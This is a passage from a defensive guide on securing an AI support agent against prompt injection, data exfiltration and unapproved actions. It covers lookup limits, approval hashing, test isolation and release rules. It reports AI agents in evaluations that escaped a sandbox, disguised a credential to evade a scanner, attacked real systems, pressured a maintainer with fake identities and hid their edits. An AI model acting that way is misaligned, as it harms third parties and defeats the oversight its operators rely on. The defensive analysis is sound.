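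NVIDIA's findings deserve more weight than the score reductions in Nagaraja and Bahsi's table because NVIDIA's team attacked running systems. However, NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or what share of attacks succeeded, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own product. In the table, cleaned-up input and separate channels lower a score from 7.5 to 5.9. A reviewer should ask for an adaptive test before accepting a similar reduction for the support assistant's filter.

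An allowlist also has to cover every route by which data can leave. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends restricting the servers that turn website names into network addresses, because an attacker can hide data in the names the agent looks up. It also warns against relying on checks inside the agent's own software if the agent can run code. An approved tool can start another program that the software can't control. The support assistant can't run code, so the company can probably enforce its list of websites in the web tool, with a network rule as a backup.

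Human approval works only if each decision covers one action. NVIDIA considers it inadequate to let an agent repeat an action freely after a user approves it once, and notes that people can get used to approving requests without reading them. For the support assistant, approving one reply shouldn't also approve the next reply to the same customer.

### Limiting path 1 to one record

NVIDIA's first recommendation, to restrict who can use an agent, won't work for a support desk that has to accept email from strangers. The company running the desk can instead restrict what the assistant can open when handling each sender's email. The specialists in Help Net Security's article recommend limiting each query to the user's own permissions when the system retrieves the data. If a customer couldn't open a record through the company's normal website, the assistant shouldn't be able to open it for them.

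The company therefore adds a server-side rule, which runs on the database server, where the model can't change it. The rule works as follows:

1. The mail system verifies that the email really came from the address it shows.
2. The harness passes that address to the database server with each lookup. The model can't supply or alter it.
3. The server finds the account registered to the address and refuses requests for any other record.
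4. If the address matches two accounts, as it does for couples who share one, the server opens neither and the email goes to staff.

The maximum exposure from path 1 falls from 40,000 records per session to one. The model may follow hostile instructions as often as before, but the server won't open anyone else's record. The attack success rate against the model therefore matters much less, since even a rate of 100 per cent wouldn't expose a second record.

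Losing a record may be just as serious for the customer concerned, so the severity doesn't fall to 1/40,000 of what it was. The limit also applies to each session separately, so someone who can pass as 50 customers could still collect 50 records by repeating the attack 50 times.

The remaining risk is that a thief takes over a customer's mailbox. The thief's email comes from the right address, so it passes the check, and the server correctly opens that customer's record. Sending the reply only to the address on file doesn't help, because the thief can read mail sent there. The mailbox may already contain the customer's old invoices, so the extra harm comes from whatever else is in the record, perhaps a home address or staff notes. Path 2 also remains open for that one record and needs its own rating.

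### Writing a residual-risk entry

A residual risk entry has to show what could still happen, why the reviewers believe it is limited, and when someone should review it again. An entry that says only "account takeover, low" doesn't give the risk owner enough information to judge the risk. This table compares a vague entry with a usable one for path 1 after its repair.

| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry |
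|---|---|---|
| Remaining path | Prompt injection may still occur | Someone who controls a customer's mailbox asks for that customer's record and receives it |
| Assumptions | None | The mail system verifies addresses; the model can't alter the address used for lookups; each session opens at most one record |
| Confidence | Low risk | High that the rule limits each session to one record; low in any estimate of how many customers' mailboxes thieves control |
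| Detection | Monitoring is in place | Staff check the lookup log when a customer reports a stolen mailbox; no alert can reliably recognise a thief's first email |
| Risk owner | Security team | Head of customer service |
| Expiry | None | 90 days after release |
| Reopening trigger | As needed | A new tool or memory feature; more sensitive data in the records; a confirmed leak by this path; any session that opens a second record |

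The vague entry would be hard to prove wrong. An engineer can test each assumption in the usable entry, and a single session that opens two records would show that it no longer holds. The confidence field has two labels because the reviewers know how the server behaves but have little evidence about how often thieves take over mailboxes. The detection field records a weakness that the risk owner should know about before signing.

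The head of customer service can accept the entry, refuse it or ask for another control, such as a code sent to the customer's phone before the assistant discloses anything from a record. Acceptance covers only the path and assumptions in the entry, so it no longer applies if the company later stores payment details in customer records, even if the 90 days haven't passed.

The expiry date prompts a review in case something has changed without anyone noticing. OpenAI prefers to give an agent extra authority for a limited time rather than permanently, and the same reasoning applies to accepted risk. When the date arrives, the owner has to renew the entry with current evidence or withdraw the permission that creates the risk. The company should decide beforehand who will switch off record lookups if the owner does neither.

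### Microsoft's list of residual risks

Published threat models tend to be less complete than this. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, for example, covers software that checks agents' actions against a company's policies. It describes the trust boundaries, applies STRIDE and matches threats to controls, then lists nine residual risks. These include policies that are valid but too permissive, people approving unsafe actions under time pressure, and agents that still hold credentials their current task doesn't need.

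None of the nine has an owner, a confidence label, an expiry date or a reopening trigger. This is mostly unavoidable, because Microsoft publishes the toolkit for other organisations and can't know who will answer for the risk in each of them. A company that adopts the toolkit has to write its own entries. But one of the nine is a defect in the toolkit itself, and Microsoft could have named an owner and a date for fixing it. The toolkit's versions for different programming languages write agents' identities in two formats, so policies that cover several languages have to recognise both.

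The same document has a table of configuration mistakes, which are easier to turn into entries because an engineer can check for each one. For example, if nobody loads a policy, the toolkit allows every action. Microsoft's remedy is to always load a policy and use strict mode, which blocks anything the policies don't permit. A company running the support assistant on this toolkit could list "strict mode is on and a policy is loaded" among its assumptions, have the harness check both whenever the assistant starts, and reopen the entry if a check fails.

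## External actions nobody approved, in use and under test

Path 3 has no attacker and leaks no data, so neither an email filter nor a restricted lookup tool would stop it. In an unapproved external action, such as the refund promise, an agent affects a system or person outside its authorised task without the required approval. In 2026, agents took such actions against open-source projects, private companies and a government portal, mostly while being tested.

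### What US agencies call a control incident

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduced the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, but they must define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

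If the support assistant sends an unapproved promise of a large refund, that is probably a control incident. If a member of staff catches the promise in a draft, it is a near-miss. The agencies advise organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores in advance, and don't fix a threshold for "significant" themselves. For path 3, the company could use a sum of money as its threshold.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is being directed by an adversary, so the agencies don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, and Paths 1 and 2 fall outside the definition. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another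 company's server without anyone telling it to.

This distinction helps developers find out why an agent misbehaved, but it is less useful to the people the agent harms. Suppose a customer writes "you must promise me a refund" in white text at the bottom of an email, and the assistant complies. The company has made the same commitment as in path 3, but the event does not count as a control incident. In an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

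The practices recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident. According to National Law Review, they also call for telling anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party wasn't the final target. But these measures are voluntary and depend on the organisation that ran the agent, so a victim may still not be told.

Companies that deploy agents aren't the guidance's main audience either. However, MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its main incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That would fill much of the gap. Until then, the company running the support assistant should use one reporting procedure for all incidents and work out the cause later, since staff may not know at first whether anyone instructed the agent.

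### Writing a scope that testers can check

OpenAI's invoice agent went outside its task when it tried to renew a subscription. The scope statement "process invoices" is too vague to show this, because the renewal does help with processing invoices. A usable scope statement lists the effects the agent may cause, the destinations it may reach, the limits on its actions and the actions that need approval, and anything not listed is out of scope.

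The entries below are invented, apart from the renewal itself.

| Part of the scope | Entry for the invoice agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted effects | Pay an invoice that matches a purchase order | Submit an invoice without a purchase order |
| Destinations | Bank accounts on file for approved vendors | Change the account number on a valid invoice |
| Limits | A maximum per invoice and per day | Submit several invoices that are each within the limit but together exceed the daily total |
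| Actions needing approval | Starting, renewing or cancelling a contract | Let a subscription the agent relies on come close to lapsing |

The renewal would pass checks on the vendor and the amount. The purchase order requirement would stop it, unless someone at the company has ordered another year of the service. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system itself should check for the purchase order. If the agent can also use the vendor's website, the company needs a control there too, or the agent could renew with a saved card.

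OpenAI also recommends that an agent pause and request approval when a legitimate task expands beyond its scope. The agent's operators should be able to see which limit stopped the work and what would justify an exception. If they can't, they may move the work to a less restricted agent.

The support assistant may send only one reply, to the customer who wrote, containing facts from that customer's record or from approved websites. The reply may go only to the address on file. Refunds, credits and discounts need approval.

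A promise is still ordinary text, but the company can make unapproved promises easier to recognise by giving the assistant a form for requesting refunds. The assistant enters the order number and amount, and the harness passes the form to a member of staff. If they approve the refund, the harness adds a fixed paragraph with a reference number to the reply. Any other sentence that commits the company to paying is unapproved, however the assistant words it.

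Testers check for this by writing complaint emails that make a refund tempting, such as one about a birthday present that arrived a week late. None of the emails contains a planted instruction. Two people read the replies separately and mark any that promise money without a reference number. Some of the complaints should deserve a refund, because otherwise an assistant that never requests one would get a perfect score. Even if the testers find no unapproved promises in 300 replies, the true rate could be close to 1 per cent, as with the filter for path 1. The residual-risk entry should therefore assume that the assistant will occasionally send an unapproved promise.

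### Tying an approval to one action

An approver who sees only "Allow the assistant to send email?" can't judge the specific email. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For a refund, the approver should see the customer, the order, the amount and the full reply. The harness should build the approval request from the tool call, because a summary written by the model could omit important details.

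The approval must then apply only to what the approver saw. One way to arrange this is as follows:

1. The harness holds the tool call and records its exact details, including the recipient, the amount and the text.
2. It calculates a hash of the record, which is a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. The approver sees the details and decides. The approval system stores the decision with the hash, the approver's name and an expiry time.
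4. Before acting, the tool's server calculates the hash of the call it has received and looks for a matching approval.
5. If there is one, and it has neither expired nor been used, the server marks it as used and carries out the action.

If the model changes a refund from 40 to 400 after the approval, the hashes no longer match and the server rejects the call. The server also rejects a second request to pay the same refund.

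The approval has to reach the server without passing through the model, which might treat some other message as permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this happen in a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking systems outside its task, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Under the procedure above, the automated reply would not have authorised any action, because there would have been no approval record.

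Approvers also become less careful as they get used to approving. If the last 500 refund requests were all sound, an approver has had little practice at refusing and will probably expect the next one to be sound too. Approving without reading is quicker and almost always gives the right answer, so nobody notices the habit until a bad request gets through. The company can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for actions with significant effects. OpenAI suggests choosing thresholds that let routine work continue and make unusual effects stand out.

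The company can also measure the problem by occasionally adding dummy requests that staff should refuse, such as a refund larger than the order, and counting how many they catch. If staff approve three out of ten, reviewers shouldn't treat approval as a dependable limit on path 3. The payment server has to recognise and discard the dummy requests so that they don't lead to real payments.

### Limiting credentials and destinations to the task

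Approval covers only the actions that the harness pauses for a decision. Credentials and network rules limit what the agent can do between those decisions.

Short-lived, task-scoped credentials, which could limit the assistant to one customer's record, suit other tools too. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context so that the model can't repeat them in its output. If an approved refund requires access to the payment system, the harness should obtain access for that payment only, then release it. OpenAI also points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A token already issued to another service may stay valid after the agent stops, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. Short credential lifetimes limit the damage if responders forget either step.

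Task-scoped credentials limit only the access that a company issues. An agent with an open internet connection may be able to create its own accounts elsewhere. OpenAI's (2026) account of incidents at outside testers describes how GPT-5.6 Sol registered with external network providers during an AISI evaluation. It also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Narrower credentials from AISI would not have prevented either action.

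An outbound allowlist can prevent this if it excludes those services. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, with all permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The list should specify what an agent may do at each destination, since a code-hosting site may offer both downloads and public posting, and an agent that needs software from it needs only the downloads. It's safer still for testers to copy the software to their own server beforehand and leave the site off the list.

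The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so the allowlist and gateway need testing like any other control.

### Agents that got past a barrier

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which tell participants to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on posting.

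This is a borderline case of "uninstructed" action. The model was following written instructions, but they came from neither its operator nor an adversary, so the case probably counts as a control incident. The harm was small, and other participants benefited from the result. OpenAI closed the submission quickly but couldn't take the result back. Six later record-setting submissions cited the closed submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

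In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and carried on. It said in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome. Approval has the same problem, because binding it to one exact action doesn't help the approver see what a series of actions will lead to.

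OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better. It then replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

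The replay is useful evidence that the repairs worked on known problems, but OpenAI published no counts, and the model may not attempt the same thing twice. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did nothing because it timed out, but a rating based on what it could have done might have been higher.

The replay covered these internal cases, not the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed in July that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, monitoring of full sessions and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use.

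In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Help Net Security, the agent accessed public and non-public files. Albanese's confirmation is grade 5 evidence that such intrusions happen, because it establishes a completed effect outside the company. It doesn't establish which control failed, so the case is less useful for choosing a repair.

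### Tests with an internet connection by mistake

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during evaluations with Irregular, a security testing company. Forkast reports that one model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded it, including a security company's scanner.

A later assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in tests of hacking ability, Anthropic had also left off the cyber safeguards that its released models have.

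A similar accident happened with OpenAI's models at Irregular. The fictional target of an exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a misconfiguration made the real site reachable. The model broke into it by exploiting what appeared to be a basic vulnerability, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Testers can avoid this coincidence by using names that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve so no public website can use them.

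Anthropic described its July incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's adherence to its developers' intentions. That seems partly fair, because an agent told that everything it can reach is simulated has little reason to spare a particular server. But a careful human tester who found a working internet connection would probably stop and ask about it. A company that wants its agents to do the same should test whether they do, but should not rely on that behaviour to protect third parties.

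### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns an evaluation in July that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do.

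The evaluation covered seven models and 122 runs. AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 of the runs. The table combines AISI's figures. The number of runs for the other models and the breakdown of the 10 runs were calculated from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
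| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the usual confidence intervals wouldn't be valid because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The token GPT-5.6 Sol reused also came from another developer's agent. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity, so the evidence is closer to one serious episode than to 19 separate failures.

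In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

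AISI gives several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible within the intended scope. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, or that they should avoid deceiving people. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, which left the rest of the internet on neither list. A scope statement should therefore exclude whatever it doesn't mention.

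Willison was surprised that AISI ran these agents without network restrictions, but not that they then attacked real targets. AISI largely accepts this criticism, saying that the risk had been acceptable with earlier models but that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, having reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations a week before it discovered the incident. AISI adds that it already restricted network access in its other evaluations.

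According to AISI, the evidence is mixed on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. The answer matters for judging the model, but the maintainer needed protection either way.

### Out-of-scope attacks in simulation

AISI then built a test to measure this behaviour without involving real people. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that other models simulated the results of every tool call. The agent faced hard cybersecurity challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be available by chance. AISI counted the runs in which the agent completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people install.

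GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI tested Astra before release, with its cyber classifiers off. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this activity, so these rates don't predict how often the released product would do it. They better indicate what could happen if those safeguards failed.

Help Net Security reports that AISI also tried stricter wording that told the agent to stay within a list of local systems, and that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Clearer instructions are worth having, but this result is a good reason not to count them as a barrier.

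The main limitation is that a model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation. It could attack more freely because it thinks nobody will be hurt, or hold back because it thinks someone is watching. AISI concludes from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. The 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol isn't comparable with its one run in 35 in July, because AISI counted a different outcome in a different environment.

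By contrast, OpenAI's own tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. Both results may be right, since a model can be more careful with office work and more aggressive in a hacking exercise. The office tests are more relevant to the support assistant, but because they come from the developer, the company should still run its own complaints test before relying on them for path 3.

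### Rules for testers

Anyone testing an agent needs written permission from the owners of every system the test may touch. For the support assistant, that may include the email provider and the company that hosts the database. The permission should list the systems, accounts and dates covered, and what the agents may use any outside connection for. The agents' instructions should match it. AISI intended its agents to attack only the simulated range, but their instructions didn't make clear whether the rest of the internet was off limits.

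Testers have to verify that the test environment is isolated before the run, not assume it from the configuration. They can try to reach their own server on the internet from inside the environment and confirm that the connection fails. They should repeat this check after every network change and also test the internal boundaries. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in a later AISI test, the internet was off but a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than intended.

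That test also shows how an isolation error can distort a measurement. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router fault let models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models therefore didn't have to complete the whole attack AISI had designed. Nobody outside was at risk this time, because the internet connection was off.

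The test should not involve live third parties. The support assistant's testers can instead use their dummy records, their test mailboxes and saved web pages hosted on their own server. If they think they need the open internet, they should have to justify it, as AISI now requires of its own evaluations. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend using agents to attack an organisation's controls only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

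A stop procedure should specify what ends a run, who can end it and how. Good triggers include any connection to an unlisted address and any new account outside the test. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, but AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. National Law Review notes that the October practices also call for pausing similar agents, which would have mattered in July because the agents were sharing accounts. Testers should rehearse stopping the agent and revoking its credentials, and they should not restart the run until someone has checked the repair.

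If an agent reaches someone outside the test, the testers have to tell them. Preparing a list of contacts before the run saves time, since the people affected may include a website's owner, its host and the model's developer. AISI identified its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. The October practices recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' own responders, who may otherwise spend days working out what happened.

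The testers should also search earlier runs for similar behaviour, since a monitor that missed one incident may have missed others. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, which is some evidence that the method works. But Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude's own behaviour, and the October practices recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking with a model from a different family.

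## When an exfiltration path should block release

By the end of testing, the reviewers have a list of paths by which the support assistant could leak data, with the evidence, severity and confidence for each. The company should agree before the review begins on how it will use these findings to decide whether to release the assistant. Otherwise, it will probably release on schedule, because the consequences of a delay are obvious to everyone, while the leaks have so far exposed only dummy customer data.

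### What reviewers need to know about each path

The decision depends on five questions:

- **Data:** How sensitive is the data, and how much could one attack expose?
- **Attacker access:** Can an outsider influence anything the agent reads?
- **Exit:** Can the agent send data somewhere the outsider can read it?
- **Independent control:** Does a limit outside the model break the path, and has anyone tested it?
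- **Confidence:** How sure are the reviewers of the other answers?

The amount of data an attack can leak is easy to underestimate, because a limit on each session doesn't cap the total across sessions. A web page with planted instructions can stay online for months and affect every customer whose question leads the assistant to it. If an assistant that can open only one record per conversation fetched such a page in 100 conversations a day and followed the instructions in 3 per cent of them, it would leak about three records a day, or about 270 in 90 days.

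For the support assistant, a leak could count as severe if one attack can expose more than one customer's data, or a single record with details that could cause lasting harm, such as medical information. Another company might set a higher limit on the number of customers, but it should do so before it sees the findings. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick a limit that allows the release.

A control blocks an exfiltration path only if it still works when the model does exactly what the attacker wants. The lookup limit on the database server meets this requirement for other customers' records, but an input filter doesn't, however well it scores in testing.

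### The four outcomes

| Outcome | When it applies | What the company does next |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The leak would be severe, an outsider can influence an input, an exit is open and no independent control breaks the path; confidence is moderate or high | Repairs the path and tests it again |
| Hold for more evidence | The leak would be severe, but the reviewers have low confidence about whether the path exists or whether a control works | Runs a named test by a set date |
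| Release with a capability removed | The path depends on a tool or data source that the agent can do without | Switches it off outside the model and reviews the path again before restoring it |
| Release with accepted risk | An independent control has passed its tests, and a risk owner accepts the harm that remains | Records the risk with an expiry date and reopening triggers |

One exfiltration path is enough to stop a release, even if a risk owner has accepted all the others. A leak that isn't severe can go straight to a risk owner without an independent control, as long as the entry clearly records that the control is missing.

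A path can block a release even when its evidence is only grade 2. Reviewers need to be sure that the agent's permissions allow the leak and that nothing outside the model prevents it, but they don't need to show that the model would follow a planted instruction.

### What published guidance supports

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* comes closest to a rule for data leaks. It advises supervising an agent that has all three risky properties, which supports the questions about data, attacker access and ways for data to leave. It doesn't distinguish between one exposed record and 40,000, or between a proven path and a suspected one.

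OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce it enough. The framework covers severe harm, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A leak of 40,000 customer records would almost certainly fall below that threshold, so the support company can't adopt it as its own.

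The framework's procedure is easier to adopt. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as the reopening triggers in a residual-risk entry.

OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders from several teams. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. These roughly match accepting a risk, holding a release and blocking it until someone fixes the problem, respectively.

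The rest of the rule is inference, since no source cited here sets the limit at one customer or combines severity and confidence in this way. There is better support for not counting filters. NVIDIA's testers routinely got past defences that relied on a model, and adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Why a severe but uncertain finding calls for a hold

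A low-confidence finding may turn out to be wrong. Whether it justifies delaying a product depends on how much harm the delay would do compared with the leak.

Let *q* be the chance that the path is real, *L* the cost of the leak and *D* the cost of waiting for a test. Releasing now costs *qL* on average. If the test is sure to reveal a real path in time for a repair, waiting costs only *D*. A hold is therefore cheaper when

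*qL* > *D*, or *q* > *D*/*L*.

Suppose a week's delay to test a suspected exfiltration path would cost $20,000, and a leak of many records would cost $2 million. If the test would always find a real path, the company should hold the release when there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the path is real. Reviewers with low confidence can rarely rule that out. If the test would find a real path only half the time, it would prevent only half the expected loss, and the break-even chance would rise to 2 per cent.

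These figures are invented, and a real company would have to guess at *q*, but the calculation shows why severity matters so much. If the leak would cost only $10,000, which is less than the cost of the delay, the company should release the assistant and run the test afterwards. If the company counts harm to customers as well as its own expenses, *L* goes up and the case for a hold gets stronger.

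The calculation also shows that a hold is worthwhile only if the company could learn something that would change its decision. The reviewers should therefore name a specific test, the person who will run it and the date the result is due. If that date passes without a result, the hold should become a block. Otherwise, a team could get its release by not running the test.

OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, pausing any work with its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Early tests had given strong results in cybersecurity, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its own framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or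 no human guidance. OpenAI stressed that the assessment was preliminary.

On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports, based on that update, that Astra's workloads would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to systems that met the new standard. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, was also on hold.

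OpenAI paused the activities that the finding made risky, but evaluation of the model continued. The support company can likewise stop the release but let engineers keep working with dummy records. Its hold should be much shorter than OpenAI's, since checking whether a tool can send a record to an outside server may take only an afternoon.

### Who may grant an exception

Sometimes a company will want to release an agent despite a block. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains the standard that safety engineering uses to decide when to stop reducing a risk. Under British safety regulation, the risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the risk owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

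By that standard, releasing the assistant with path 1 open would be hard to justify. Adding one rule on a database server reduces the exposure from 40,000 records per session to one.

The head of customer service can accept the risks that remain after a repair, but shouldn't be able to override a block alone, because that department benefits from the launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. A smaller company could reserve exceptions for its chief executive, who would first have to read written objections from the heads of security and privacy. The board should also receive the objections.

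Senior leaders have a reason to favour release too. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework and has since left, has written that the company lacks the necessary care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports both his criticism and OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

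A lawsuit's allegations aren't findings, and Robinson describes only one company, but any company with a launch date is under some of the same pressure. Recording the objections and the name of whoever overruled them will make that person answer for the decision, though it won't remove the pressure.

An exception should specify which customers it affects, what else will limit the harm and when it ends. Working this out may lead to a smaller release, such as a trial with 200 customers who have agreed to take part, using a database copy that contains only their records. The trial would still need an exception if path 1 were open, but it would put 200 people's data at risk instead of 40,000.

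### Applying the rule to the support assistant

| Path and controls | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Path 1, with only the input filter | Block |
| Path 1, with the server-side lookup limit | Release with accepted risk, if the risk owner agrees |
| Path 2, with the lookup limit but unrestricted web requests | Block |
| Path 2, with the web tool switched off | Release with a capability removed |
| Path 2, with web requests limited to approved addresses | Release with accepted risk, if the risk owner agrees |

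Path 1 can still block release even though the filter had no leaks in 300 runs, and a much better result wouldn't change that. If the filter reduced the attack success rate to one in 10,000 and each success exposed all 40,000 records, an attacker who made 100 attempts would obtain 400 records on average (100 × 0.0001 × 40,000). With the lookup limit and no filter, 100 emails from one customer's mailbox would expose only that customer's record, even if the model followed the instructions in every one.

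With the lookup limit in place, the path need not block release once engineers have tested the limit with forged sender addresses and the head of customer service has accepted the remaining risk from stolen mailboxes.

Path 2 starts as a hold because the reviewers have so far judged it only from the diagram and the permissions. They can test it without the model. A tester opens a dummy customer's record with the lookup tool, puts the marker from the record in a web address on the tester's own server, and requests that address with the web tool. If the marker appears in the server's log, nothing outside the model keeps the record from leaving, and the hold becomes a block. That decision doesn't depend on how often the model would make such a request, which this test doesn't measure.

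The lookup limit doesn't make path 2 safe, since an attacker could use one hostile page to collect a record from each of many customers. Switching off the web tool is the quickest way to close the path. If the assistant needs web pages, the company can follow the travel assistant example in *Agents Rule of Two*, which allows visits only to addresses from trusted sources, not ones the assistant has constructed itself. The support assistant's harness could offer a numbered list of complete addresses, so that the model only picks a number.

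The choice of page can still carry a little information. Choosing one of 64 pages conveys six bits, so the assistant could signal a ten-digit phone number, which contains about 33 bits, in six requests, but only to someone who can see which pages it fetched. An outsider learns nothing if the company hosts all the pages itself. If some are on other companies' websites, the risk entry should mention this leak, and the harness should limit the number of requests per conversation.

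### Objections to the rule

A rule against leaks might leave few useful agents to release, because many need all three of Meta's risky properties. Meta expects some popular uses to be hard to fit into *Agents Rule of Two*, such as background work where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

An agent can have all three properties and still pass, provided an independent control blocks each severe path. The repaired support assistant still reads strangers' emails, opens customer records and sends replies, and it loses only access that its task never required.

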